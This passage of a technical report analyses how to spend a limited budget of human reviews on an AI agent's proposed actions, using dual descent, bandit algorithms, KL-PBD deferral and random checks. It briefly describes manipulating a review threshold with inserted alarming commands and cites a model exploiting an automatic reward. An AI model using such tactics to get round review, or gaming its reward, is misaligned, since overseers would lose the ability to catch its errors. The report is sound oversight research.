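If the price does reach zero, the number can only be smaller than this. The method can't overspend by much, because no action qualifies for review once the price exceeds every value. If no review in the billing example is worth more than 1 unit, the starting price is 0.5 and η is 0.115, the engineer can't run out of reviews before about action 294, whatever the agent proposes. Balseiro and colleagues prove a general version of this for every possible sequence of actions.

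### Why its regret grows like √T

The proof by Balseiro and colleagues has three steps, shown here for reviews that each use one unit of the budget. Let ρ = B/T, and let v_max be the largest possible value of a review. The values are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

The first step uses duality to bound the oracle, which is the hindsight optimum. For any price λ, the oracle's expected value per action is at most

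D(λ) = ρλ + E[max(0, v − λ)].

While reviews remain, the policy's expected value at action t is D(λ_t) minus the expected value of λ_t(ρ − x_t), where ρ is the planned number of reviews per action and x_t is the number actually used. Over these actions, the policy therefore falls behind the oracle by at most the expected sum of λ_t(ρ − x_t).

The second step bounds that sum with a standard result about online gradient descent, which holds for any fixed comparison price λ ≥ 0:

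Σ λ_t(ρ − x_t) ≤ Σ λ(ρ − x_t) + (λ − λ_1)²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ (ρ − x_t)².

The last two terms are the loss from not knowing the right price. With a small η, the price moves away slowly from a bad starting point, while a large η makes it fluctuate too much.

The third step handles the case where reviews run out early. If they last all day, setting λ = 0 removes the first term on the right. If they run out after action τ, the oracle can gain at most ρv_max per action on average over the remaining T − τ actions. Setting λ = v_max makes the first term −v_max ρ(T − τ), which exactly cancels that maximum gain. Overspending early has already raised the price, and this increase offsets the missing reviews at the end.

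Only the two terms with η remain. With a starting price of v_max/2 and the best step size, they add up to

regret ≤ ½ v_max √(Tρ(1 − ρ)).

For 400 actions and 20 reviews, the bound for equal costs is 2.2 units when v_max is 1, and the hindsight optimum is at most 20. Balseiro and colleagues allow several budgets and unequal costs, so their general bound has larger constants. If the price starts at zero, that bound is 440 units for the same day, which is uninformative because the optimum is at most 20. It becomes informative only after about 177,000 actions, so an engineer with a short run should use the bound for equal costs or simulate the policy.

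No algorithm can improve on √T regret for every distribution, but some do better on particular kinds. Lu and colleagues note that regret of order log T is possible when the dual function curves sharply around its lowest point, so that the price can be estimated accurately from the data. The algorithms they cite for this repeatedly solve a linear program using all the data so far. Zhang cites algorithms that keep regret bounded when there are finitely many kinds of action, even if the distribution is unknown.

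### When the mix of actions changes

Balseiro and colleagues prove guarantees for several patterns of arrival. One of them covers an adversary that alters some of the actions.

| How actions arrive | Guarantee for dual descent |
|---|---|
| Independently, from one unknown distribution | Regret of order √T |
| As above, but an adversary alters r of them | Regret of order √T or r, whichever is larger |
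| From a Markov chain whose past soon stops mattering | Regret of order √T log T |
| In repeating cycles of q actions | Regret of order √(qT) |
| In any order an adversary chooses | A share B/T of the hindsight optimum over long runs |

The guarantee for altered actions also applies when the distribution drifts. Suppose 2% of the morning's actions and 8% of the afternoon's are dangerous, instead of 5% all day. The extra regret is at most the sum of each action's distance from the average mix, which is 400 × 0.03 = 12 units, out of the 20 at stake. Balseiro and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since even one change of distribution can make every algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T.

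The guarantee for repeating cycles is useful only if the cycles are short. If each cycle is a working day of 400 actions, √(qT) over 100 days is 4,000, but 2,000 reviews can be worth at most 2,000 units.

An adversary that chooses every action can make low regret impossible. Suppose the engineer has 20 reviews, and each of the first 200 actions is worth 1 unit. The last 200 are worth either nothing or 2 units each, and the engineer cannot know which in advance. If the engineer uses s reviews in the first half, the regret is 20 − s when the second half is worthless and s when it is valuable. These add up to 20, so the larger is at least 10. In a run twice as long with twice the budget, the larger regret would be at least 20, so regret grows in proportion to T.

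The engineer can still guarantee two-thirds of the oracle's value in both cases by using two-thirds of the reviews in the first half. An adversary with more levels of value can keep making later reviews worth more, which reduces the guaranteed share to B/T in the worst case. Balseiro and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ball and Queyranne that guarantees at least 1/n when reviews can have only n different values. With three risk classes, the engineer would be guaranteed a third of the oracle's value instead of 5%.

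Dual descent is also harder to manipulate than a method that learns a review threshold from the first few actions and then keeps it. Someone who inserts 20 alarming but harmless commands at the start of the day could leave that method's threshold too high until evening. Dual descent would lower the threshold again once those commands stopped, although the reviews used on them would be lost.

### How online policies fail in practice

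A policy can run out of reviews by noon if the price starts too low and adjusts too slowly. With uniform values and a starting price of 0.5, half the actions qualify, so the policy would use up 20 reviews in about 40 actions if the price hardly moved. The limit of action 294 assumes a step size of η = 0.115. With η = 0.01, the method doesn't guarantee that any reviews are left after the first part of the day. To choose η, the company needs a rough estimate of the largest value, and it should test its choice on past days.

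If the price stays too high, some reviews are left unused at the end of the day. After five reviews in quick succession, the price takes 95 passes to fall back to its earlier level. If the burst came at action 350, the price would still be too high when the day ended. An engineer who sees this can switch to the b/s rule for the last part of the day, since that rule reviews almost everything once the number of reviews left is close to the number of actions left.

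The worst failure comes from a burst of risky actions late in the day. Suppose the agent proposes 380 routine actions, each worth $100 to review, and then 20 deletions, each worth $6,000. During the routine actions, the price settles near $100 and the engineer uses about 19 reviews, leaving only one for the deletions. The engineer earns $7,900, which is 6.6% of the hindsight optimum of $120,000 and barely above the worst-case guarantee of 5%.

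A reserve would prevent most of this loss. If the engineer keeps 10 reviews for actions worth more than $5,000, they use about nine of the other 10 during the quiet period. That leaves 11 for the deletions, and the engineer earns $66,900. On a day without deletions, holding the reserve to the end loses $1,000. In this example, the reserve is worthwhile if such a burst happens on more than about 1.7% of days. The engineer can recover most of the $1,000 by releasing the reserve shortly before the end, when few dangerous actions can still arrive.

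With a forecast, the company can plan reviews for the whole day. The migration schedule might show that the agent will copy records until 3 p.m. and then delete old tables. Dual descent can then use a different target for each period, such as four reviews before 3 p.m. and 16 after, instead of the same B/T at every action. If the forecast is wrong, these targets can do more harm than an even pace. Balseiro and colleagues cite an algorithm by Esfandiari and colleagues that has sublinear regret when the forecast is perfect and still guarantees a share of the optimum when it isn't, though that share falls as the forecast gets worse. A company using a forecast could similarly hold back a few reviews, so that one wrong schedule doesn't leave the deletions unchecked.

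### A price for checking language models' work

*JOVE* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of price to control spending on language models. A planning model first splits a question into a graph of smaller tasks, some of which need the results of others. The system then chooses one of several models for each task and decides which results to send for a paid check. The checker can be a person or another model, though in the experiments it was a model.

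After each question, JOVE updates its price with

λ_{t+1} = max{0, λ_t + α(c_t − γ)},

where c_t is the total spent on the question, γ is the budget per question and α is the step size. For each task, JOVE weighs a model's expected accuracy against its priced cost, and it has to keep the whole graph within a time limit.

A check is worthwhile when the information it would give about the model is worth more than the check's priced cost. The check comes too late to correct the current answer, so it only improves the choice of models for later questions. If every model's accuracy were already known, JOVE would never request a check. But a billing review can stop a harmful action, so it would still be worthwhile even if the agent's error rate were known perfectly.

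The experiments used four sets of reasoning questions, with a budget of $0.0002 per question. Two simpler methods used fixed rules to assign cheaper or more expensive models to later tasks in a graph.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| JOVE | 49.5% | $0.00022 |
| Rule with rising costs | 40.1% | $0.00022 |
| Rule with falling costs | 40.3% | $0.00020 |
| One model reasoning step by step, with no budget | 49.8% | $0.00082 |

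JOVE matched the unlimited model's accuracy at about a quarter of the cost. It also outperformed the fixed rules, which shows the benefit of learning which model suits which task but does not isolate the effect of the price. On one set of difficult science questions, accuracy was low when JOVE gave checks little weight, stayed steady over a wide middle range of weights, and fell when checks used too much of the money needed for answering.

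JOVE exceeded its budget on all four sets, by between 1.5% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues' proof that average spending meets the budget in the long run assumes that the system knows the true costs and accuracies, but JOVE has to estimate them. JOVE also starts its price at zero, so it counts early spending as free. Average costs moved towards or below the budget as the system learned. A software company can absorb a few expensive questions at the start, but a billing engineer with a hard limit of 20 reviews would need a sensible starting price.

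## Learn from reviews when unreviewed actions give no feedback

The online policies described so far rely on the company knowing the value of a review when the action arrives. In practice, the company has to learn from earlier reviews how often each kind of action is wrong. This is a case of selective feedback, because only reviewed actions provide that information. Selective feedback can leave a policy that otherwise allocates its reviews well stuck with wrong estimates of these error rates.

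### How a policy gets stuck

Suppose the billing migration lasts 20 days, with 8,000 actions and 400 reviews. One hundred of the actions correct customer addresses, and 20% of these corrections are wrong. A wrong correction does $1,000 of harm, a review always catches it, and the price of a review is $100. Reviewing is worthwhile when the error rate is above 10%, so the engineer should review all 100 corrections.

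The policy isn't given the error rate, so it estimates it as (errors found + 1)/(reviews + 2). This estimate starts at 50%, and the policy reviews the next correction as long as the estimate is at least 10%. In this run, the first nine corrections happen to be right.

| Reviews so far | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Next correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | Review |
| 3 | 0 | 20% | Review |
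| 8 | 0 | 10% | Review |
| 9 | 0 | 9.1% | Pass |

The tenth correction goes unreviewed, so the policy's estimate stays at 9.1% and the eleventh goes unreviewed too. This continues through the hundredth. About 18 of the 91 unreviewed corrections are wrong and do $18,200 of harm. Reviewing all 91 would have cost $9,100 at the going price.

The probability of nine right corrections in a row is 0.8⁹, or 13%. The policy can also get stuck later, after finding an error or two, which raises the total probability of getting stuck to 19%.

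The opposite mistake, overestimating the error rate, corrects itself. If only 2% of the corrections are wrong but the first review happens to find an error, the policy keeps reviewing until its estimate falls, which wastes a few reviews. An estimate that is too low can last for the whole run because the policy stops reviewing the corrections. It would then also miss a change for the worse, such as a new version of the agent that starts mixing up postcodes.

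### Two worlds that look the same

More data of other kinds may not help. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies an agent with a free but possibly misleading signal, such as its own assessment of a software patch. The agent can also buy audits, which reveal hidden facts during a task, and verifications, which reveal afterwards whether the task succeeded.

Wang compares two possible worlds. All reports and audit results have the same probabilities in both, but whatever succeeds in one fails in the other. For example, the old billing system may store a date as 03/04 without indicating whether it means 3 April or 4 March. The agent's tests will pass whichever way it converts the dates.

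Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's success rates in the two worlds. Since nothing succeeds in both, J₁ + J₂ ≤ 1, so every policy has a success rate of at most 1/2 in at least one world. A learner that requests no verification gets data from the same distribution in both worlds, so it chooses each policy with the same probability in both. In at least one world, its regret is therefore at least V* − 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, where V* is the best possible success rate. In the date example, V* is 1, so this regret is at least 1/2.

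Human review is unnecessary if other data show how an action turned out. For example, a checksum that fails whenever a copied record is wrong could replace reviews of copying jobs. But if a test passes with either of two date formats, a person who knows the right format still needs to check which one the agent used.

Verifying a small share of responses can be enough to correct a flawed reward. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic using an automatic reward that the model could exploit, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. When Wang also verified 5% of the responses during training and used the results to correct the reward, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with full verification. The billing engineer can also check 5% of actions, but if all of those reviews go to the highest-scoring actions, the engineer learns nothing about the rest.

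The company therefore needs some exploration reviews of actions that the policy would otherwise let pass. If it reviews each of these actions with probability ε, an average of (1 − ε)/ε errors will pass unreviewed before a review catches the first one, whatever the error rate. If ε is 5%, that is 19 errors.

### Bandits with knapsacks

In bandits with knapsacks, the decision-maker picks one of m options in each of T rounds and observes only that option's reward and resource use. Both come from that option's distribution, which is fixed but unknown.

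Let OPT be the expected total reward of the oracle, which knows these distributions. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that regret is at most

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B),

where B is the smallest budget. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, again apart from logarithmic factors.

The first term is the reward lost to learning without a budget. The second is a fraction √(m/B) of the oracle's reward, and that fraction grows as the budget shrinks. With two options, 20 reviews and an OPT of 20 units, the formula gives 12.6 units, or 63% of OPT. With 2,000 reviews and an OPT of 2,000, it gives 126 units, or 6%.

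One of their algorithms keeps a weight for each resource, much as dual descent does. For each option, it assumes the highest reward and lowest resource use that are plausible given the data so far, then picks the option with the most reward per unit of weighted resource use. These assumptions favor options with few trials, so the algorithm keeps trying them until the data rule them out. But each trial can also use up budget that would have earned more reward elsewhere, so exploration sacrifices more reward than it would without budgets.

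In *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the rewards and costs. As in the earlier adversarial results, they bound the ratio of the oracle's reward to the algorithm's, not the regret. Their oracle is the best fixed mix of options, such as reviewing a random 30% of actions. The ratio grows like log T, and they prove that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly.

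The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a pair of cases in which no algorithm can guarantee more than four-fifths of this oracle's reward. The same limit applies to a simple review problem with 40 actions and 20 reviews. Each of the first 20 actions is worth 0.5 units to review. The last 20 are either all worth 1 unit each or all worth nothing, and the engineer can't know which in advance.

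| | Last 20 worth 1 each | Last 20 worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed mix | 15, by reviewing half the actions at random | 10, by reviewing everything until the budget runs out |
| Policy that uses 16 reviews in the first half | 12 | 8 |

Using more reviews in the first half would lower the share in the first case, and using fewer would lower it in the second.

Immorlica and colleagues' bound on the ratio also grows in proportion to the number of budgets, and *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) credits Kesselheim and Singla with reducing this growth to logarithmic.

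Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* that when the budget B is a fixed share of T, an algorithm can guarantee (B/T + β)/(1 + β) of the oracle's reward in the long run. Here β is the amount of budget that each pass restores, and the oracle is the best single option with no budget limit. Without replenishment, the guaranteed share is B/T, the same as for dual descent. If the company added one review for every 20 passes, the billing engineer's guaranteed share would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

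### Where review fits badly

Bandits with Knapsacks assumes that every choice reveals its own reward. Letting an action pass without review reveals no reward, so an algorithm can't compare passing with reviewing by trying both.

The company can partly fix this problem by measuring rewards relative to passing, that is, letting the action through without review. Passing then always earns zero, and a review earns the harm it prevents, which the engineer learns by doing the review. A generous estimate of a review's value is therefore a pessimistic estimate of how much harm the agent would do without it.

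The repair is incomplete because the engineer misses some errors, including most of those in rules like the new tax-rounding rule. After 20 reviews of such rules find no errors, the company can correctly conclude that more reviews of this kind would catch few. But it can't tell whether the rules are right or the engineer is missing their errors.

### Paying only to observe

Some checks, such as an audit of yesterday's actions, reveal an error without preventing it. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues study this case in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023). The decision-maker receives the chosen option's reward whether or not they observe it, but each observation subtracts c from their total. Regret is how far that total falls short of what they would get by always picking the best option with no deductions. They prove that, in the worst case, regret over T choices must grow at least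 like c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

The rate comes from balancing two losses. If two options differ by Δ per round, telling which is better takes about 1/Δ² observations. Each observation adds a loss of c, for a total of c/Δ². Choosing the worse option without checking loses TΔ over T rounds. The two losses are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3)T^(2/3). For 8,000 rounds and c = 1, that is 400 units, while √T is about 89.

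One of their algorithms matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, by stopping observations once the largest plausible difference between options is too small to be worth measuring. Like the policy that got stuck on addresses, it never observes again, but here this is safe because the algorithm has already ruled out any difference that matters and the options never change.

Learning from a review before execution costs less than learning from a later audit, since the review can also prevent harm. If a review costs $100 and prevents an expected $95 of harm, the information costs only $5. In general, when reviewing loses Δ compared with passing, 1/Δ² reviews lose a total of 1/Δ. This equals TΔ when Δ = 1/√T, so both losses are √T. Advance reviews can therefore achieve regret of order √T, while later audits can't do better than order T^(2/3).

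### KL-PBD

KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues designed for busy experts, achieves the √T rate. In each round, a language model answers a question and gives one of K confidence levels. The system either releases the answer or sends the question to a queue for experts, who always answer correctly. It finds out whether the model was right only after an expert answers the question, so it gets no feedback on the answers it releases.

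A wrong answer costs c_e, and each question in the queue incurs a waiting cost every round. Let h_j be the model's accuracy at level j. Releasing an answer then has an expected cost of c_e(1 − h_j). Let M be the cost of sending the question, which includes the expert's time and the additional waiting it causes later. The best policy sends the question when

h_j < 1 − M/c_e.

M plays the same role as λ, but it depends on the length of the queue and the number of rounds left. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for using an expert and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and experts can deal with a question in 35% of rounds. With these values, the threshold is at most about 69%, so the best policy always releases answers more likely than that to be correct. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and the queue can hold at most eight questions.

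The algorithm has to learn h_j, and it does so pessimistically. Suppose experts have checked N answers at some level and found a share ĥ of them right. KL-PBD uses the lowest accuracy a ≤ ĥ that satisfies

N × kl(ĥ, a) ≤ log T + log log T,

where kl(ĥ, a) = ĥ log(ĥ/a) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − a)). This quantity is larger when the observed share would be more surprising at a true accuracy of a. With no checked answers, the estimate is zero. In each round, KL-PBD updates its estimates with any new expert answers, recalculates the threshold, and sends the question if the estimate for its level is below the threshold.

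In the address example, reviews are immediate and the threshold is 90% accuracy. After nine right corrections, the simple policy estimated the agent's accuracy at 90.9% and stopped reviewing. KL-PBD would use an estimate of 29% and keep reviewing. In a run of 8,000 actions, it would stop reviewing only after 107 right corrections in a row. There are only 100 corrections, so it would review them all. Reviewing them all is the best choice if 20% are wrong, but if only 2% are wrong, each review loses $80.

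The table shows the expected loss compared with an oracle that knows the error rate. The longer run has 800,000 actions, including 10,000 address corrections.

| | 100 corrections | 10,000 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate, 20% wrong | $1,600 | $190,000 |
| Simple estimate, 2% wrong | $900 | $900 |
| KL-PBD, 20% wrong | about $0 | about $0 |
| KL-PBD, 2% wrong | $8,000 | about $25,000 |

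For a kind of action that comes up only 100 times, the simple policy has the smaller worst-case loss. Pessimism does better in the longer run, where the simple policy's loss grows in proportion to the number of corrections.

### KL-PBD's regret bounds and experiments

Saketos and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret against their oracle, which knows each h_j. The first is of order K log T/γ, where γ is the smallest nonzero distance between any h_j and any threshold the oracle might use. The second holds however small γ is, and is of order √(KT) apart from logarithmic factors. The experiments use 21 levels and 100,000 rounds. At those values, ignoring constants, the first bound is lower only if γ is above about 17 percentage points.

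The proof is complicated because M also depends on the estimated accuracies. If KL-PBD underestimates accuracy at every level, it overestimates the future need for experts. This raises M, so KL-PBD may release an answer that the oracle would have sent to an expert.

They also prove that these rates are close to the best possible. In the long run, any algorithm that performs well whatever the accuracies are must have a regret of at least

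c_e log T × Σ (h_j − τ)/kl(h_j, τ),

where τ is the oracle's threshold for an empty queue with many rounds left. The sum covers only levels with accuracy above τ, which are the ones the oracle can safely release. To be sure that an answer is good enough, an algorithm has to send about log T/kl(h_j, τ) such answers to the experts, and each loses c_e(h_j − τ). In the longer address run with 2% wrong, the formula gives about $21,000, so even the best algorithm could save little of KL-PBD's $25,000. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on order √(KT) either.

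Saketos and colleagues tested two small Qwen models on GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions). Each model answered every question 20 times, and the number of matching answers set the confidence level. The researchers then simulated 100,000 rounds with each of the six combinations of model and dataset, using the known correct answers in place of experts.

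Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on the two mathematics sets. On MedMCQA, accuracy hardly varied with agreement unless all 20 answers matched. Even then, only 79% of the larger model's answers and 68% of the smaller one's were right. A policy that treated 95% agreement as 95% accuracy was competitive on the mathematics sets, but on MedMCQA its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. A version that used plain averages instead of pessimistic estimates got stuck as described above.

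KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. KL-PBD, the proven version, therefore seems more cautious than it needs to be, as it was with the 100 address corrections. Accounting for the queue helped only when experts couldn't keep up.

KL-PBD does not limit the total number of reviews. It assumes that experts never make mistakes and that questions arrive independently of the system's earlier decisions.

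Réveillard and colleagues avoid the trap without estimating accuracies. They represent each question as a point in d dimensions and let the system guess only if the point lies inside a region enclosed by questions that experts gave the same label. Regret grows like (log T)^d, but only if the number of questions, T, is at least exponential in d, which means about 22,000 questions for 10 dimensions.

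### Deferral under a total budget

Reid and colleagues limit the total spent on experts. Their algorithm makes optimistic estimates of how well the human and the machine will do on each case, and subtracts a penalty that grows when spending runs ahead of the budget. In one version, the algorithm receives only the result of the chosen decision-maker. In the other, it also receives the result the machine would have had on cases sent to the human.

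In both versions, whenever the system relies on the machine, it learns how well the machine did. For example, an investment firm can see afterwards how a machine's choice performed. The billing company often can't, so it faces a trap that Reid and colleagues' setting doesn't have.

When the budget is a fixed share of the T cases, their regret bound is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe each case. Regret is measured against an oracle, the best fixed policy that meets the budget on average. The bound requires a budget above about √d × T^(3/4). To meet that condition with a budget of 5%, a run would need about 160,000 actions with one feature and about 64 million with 20. These figures are only orders of magnitude. In a simulation with 20 features, 50,000 cases and a budget of 8,000, regret grew sublinearly even though the condition calls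 for a budget of about 15,000.

Another experiment used records of 396 people solving packing puzzles, with a simple program as the machine. Regret grew roughly as T^(2/3) instead of √T, possibly because results varied more on harder puzzles, which the proof does not allow for. Regret was much higher when the budget was tight, since the system had fewer chances to learn what people were good at. In the main experiments, the system always received the machine's results, so they don't show how it performs with less feedback.

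### Allocating labels to estimate error rates

Besides stopping individual errors, the company may want to know how reliable each kind of action is. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a similar problem in surveys. A language model cheaply predicts people's answers, and a limited number of human answers corrects the predictions. The aim is to estimate the average answer to every question as accurately as possible.

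If the difficulty of each question were known, the best number of human answers to collect for it would be proportional to √(wA/c). Here w is the question's importance, c is the cost of an answer, and A is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions. In a survey of 68 questions, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If importance and cost were the same for every question, the hardest should get about 3.2 times as many answers as the easiest.

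Their algorithm has to learn A from the answers it buys. It uses an upper confidence bound on A, a high but plausible estimate, and buys the next answer for the question with the largest estimated reduction in error per dollar. A is uncertain for a question with few human answers, so its upper bound stays high until the algorithm has collected enough answers to it.

The algorithm's estimation error exceeds that of an oracle that knows every A by an amount of order ln B/B². In a simulation with 2,000 answers, its error measure was 3.4% above the oracle's, while equal allocation's was 36.4% above. The gain was much smaller on the real survey, where the algorithm matched the accuracy of equal allocation with at most 4.5% fewer human answers.

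A company could divide its exploration reviews in this way, giving deletions and payments high importance. But the survey rule measures how accurate the estimates are, not how much harm the reviews prevent. Under this rule, the company would keep reviewing a kind of action with an uncertain error rate even if learning the rate couldn't change what the company does.

### Random checks that control error rates

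Another approach sets a maximum error rate and lets the number of checks vary. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use an easily computed score to sort answers into three groups. The system rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends the rest to a reliable check that takes more resources. It also checks a small random share of the answers that it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these random checks, it could keep accepting wrong answers without detecting the errors.

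The system adjusts its thresholds after each check. If it checks 5% of the high-scoring answers, each wrong answer it finds among them represents about 20 such answers, so it moves the threshold 20 times as far as it would for a result from a group it always checks.

They prove that the share of wrong answers accepted without a check stays below the target plus a margin, and likewise for right answers rejected. This holds for any stream of answers, including one that depends on earlier decisions. The main part of the margin for wrong acceptances is

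√(2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)),

where N is the number of wrong answers, q is the lowest probability of a check, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With q and δ both at 5%, the margin falls to five percentage points only after about 70,000 wrong answers. The guarantee therefore means little for a single day of billing actions.

In tests on Sudoku puzzles, checking every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles with an average of 5.32 checks per puzzle. The method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the low-compute score alone solved 33.6%. The system uses as many checks as it needs to maintain its error rates, so on a bad day it could need far more than 20.

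In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) extend the method to learn which of several cheap verifiers to use. They keep the same kind of error control and prove a regret of order √T relative to the best single verifier in hindsight, where regret counts both cost and accuracy.

Their experiments also show how large the margin can be in short runs. On four sets of 200 to 600 problems, the target was to accept at most 20% of wrong answers. Kiyani and colleagues' method, run with either of two verifiers, accepted between 26% and 84%, while the new method accepted between 14% and 20%. Part of the improvement may come from the new method also using how many of the model's answers to the same question agree. Its random checks only provide feedback, so a wrong answer with a high score still goes through. A billing company should instead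 stop any wrong action that an exploration review finds.

### What each method observes and guarantees

The bounds are hard to compare directly because the methods differ in their feedback and oracles. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term.

| Method | What it observes | What the proof bounds | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits with knapsacks | Reward and resource use of the chosen option | Regret: √(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B) | Best online policy with known distributions |
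| The same with adversarial rewards | The same | Ratio of rewards: log T | Best fixed mix of options |
| Costly observations | The chosen option's reward, if paid for | Regret: c^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Best option, with no payments |
| KL-PBD | Whether the model was right, once an expert has answered | Regret: K log T/γ or √(KT) | Best policy with the same queue and known accuracies |
| Deferral under a total budget | Result of the chosen decision-maker, sometimes also the machine's | Regret: d√T, for large budgets | Best fixed policy that meets the budget on average |
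| Label allocation | A human answer and a prediction for the chosen question | Extra estimation error: ln B/B² | Allocation with known difficulties |
| Random checks, one verifier | Whether an answer was right, if checked | Rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection | None |
| Random checks, several verifiers | The same, plus the chosen verifier's score | The same rates, and regret of √T | Best single verifier in hindsight |

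None of these methods combines a hard limit on reviews with feedback that comes only from reviewed actions. Adding a budget check to KL-PBD would keep it within 20 reviews, but its regret bounds would no longer apply.

### Exploring with 20 reviews a day

Suppose the billing engineer uses two of the 20 daily reviews for exploration, on actions picked at random from the 382 that would otherwise pass. Each of those actions has about a 0.5% chance of being reviewed, so about 190 errors pass before the engineer catches the first. If 40 of each day's actions are address corrections and 20% of those are wrong, the first catch takes about 24 working days.

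Exploration at this rate doesn't help with a one-day migration, but it can help a company that runs the same agent for months, especially if it pools results from several engineers. The company can also limit exploration to actions whose errors would be expensive. If the engineer picks the two daily reviews at random from only the day's 40 payments, each payment has a 5% chance of review, and about 19 errors go unnoticed before the first is caught.

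For a short migration, the company needs to learn about the agent before it starts. The company could run the agent on a copy of last month's data and check the results for each kind of action. The engineer would then begin with a better estimate of each error rate and could use nearly all 20 reviews to prevent harm.

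## Model how a review changes the agent's later actions

The methods so far account for budget coupling but not for trajectory coupling, in which a review changes the agent's later actions. An error that nobody catches often causes others, and correcting it prevents them. A policy that scores each action alone leaves out this benefit of reviewing.

### An early error that spreads

Suppose the agent writes a table that matches old customer accounts to new ones (step 1). It then uses the table to move unpaid invoices (step 2) and to issue refunds (step 3). The table is wrong with probability 0.3, and a wrong table does 2 units of harm by itself. If it stays wrong, steps 2 and 3 are both wrong. Otherwise, each is wrong with probability 0.1. Each error in step 2 or 3 does 10 units of harm. A review always fixes the reviewed step and nothing else, so correcting the invoices leaves the table wrong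 for the refunds.

Without reviews, steps 2 and 3 are each wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Reviewing the table in step 1 saves 0.6 on that step and lowers the error probability of each later step from 0.37 to 0.1, which saves another 2.7 per step. The total saving is 0.6 + 2.7 + 2.7 = 6.0. Scoring each review alone misses the later savings and ranks step 1 last, with 0.6 against 3.7 for each of the other steps.

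| Steps reviewed | Expected harm left | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 and one later step | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| All three | 0 | 8.0 |

The best single step to review is step 1, but the best pair is steps 2 and 3. A greedy planner, which adds the most valuable remaining review each time, starts with step 1 and can then reach only 7.0. Reviewing both later steps catches the errors that spread from the table, so fixing the table as well saves only its own 0.6.

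The greedy choice is right again when more steps depend on the table. If m later steps use it, reviewing the table saves 0.6 + 2.7m. With three later steps, reviewing the table and one of those steps saves 9.7, while reviewing two of the steps saves 7.4. In a migration where a hundred steps use the same table, the table should clearly be reviewed first.

Greedy planning also has a guarantee here, because planning one review never makes another more valuable. This property, called submodularity, ensures that a pair of reviews chosen greedily is worth at least 75% of the best pair. In the example, it is worth 95%. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends such guarantees to policies that use each result to choose the next review, provided that no result can raise the expected value of a remaining review. The example breaks this condition, because if the engineer finds an error in step 2, the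 table is probably wrong, and the value of reviewing step 3 rises from 3.7 to 8.3.

### Evidence that early errors spread

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. In 56 runs, restoring the agent to an earlier point would not have been enough, because it would have repeated the same faulty plan or policy, so a reviewer would have had to correct the plan.

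These figures probably make early reviews look more useful than they are. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents repair early errors themselves. It also recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, and it used a language model to annotate the runs.

An agent can also make more errors because its record contains earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. They counted an update as correct if it was right given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of inserted errors rose. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it. Many current agents use such models, so their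 errors are more likely to spread through files and plans, like the account table, than through this effect.

### A decision process with the budget in the state

The Markov decision process from the start of the report can represent these links. Let h be the history of everything the software has observed, including the action now proposed, and let b be the remaining budget. The history doesn't reveal whether an unreviewed table is right, so the process uses the probability of an error given h.

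The earlier reward, v for a review and zero for a pass, has to change because it would favor a policy that catches errors it had allowed to spread. Reviewing steps 1 and 2 would earn only 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, less than the 3.7 for reviewing step 2 alone, even though reviewing both avoids almost twice as much harm. The reward r(h, x) should be minus the expected harm of the current action, whether or not it is reviewed, minus any loss from delay and wrong rejections.

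The best total reward from a state then satisfies the Bellman equation

W(h, b) = max over x of { r(h, x) + E[W(h′, b − cx)] }.

Here x is 1 for a review and 0 for a pass, c is the cost of the review, and h′ is the next history, whose probability depends on x. A review is possible only if c ≤ b, and W is zero after the last action.

Let h₁ be the next history after a review and h₀ the next history after a pass. Reviewing is better when

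v + E[W(h₁, b)] − E[W(h₀, b)] > E[W(h₁, b)] − E[W(h₁, b − c)].

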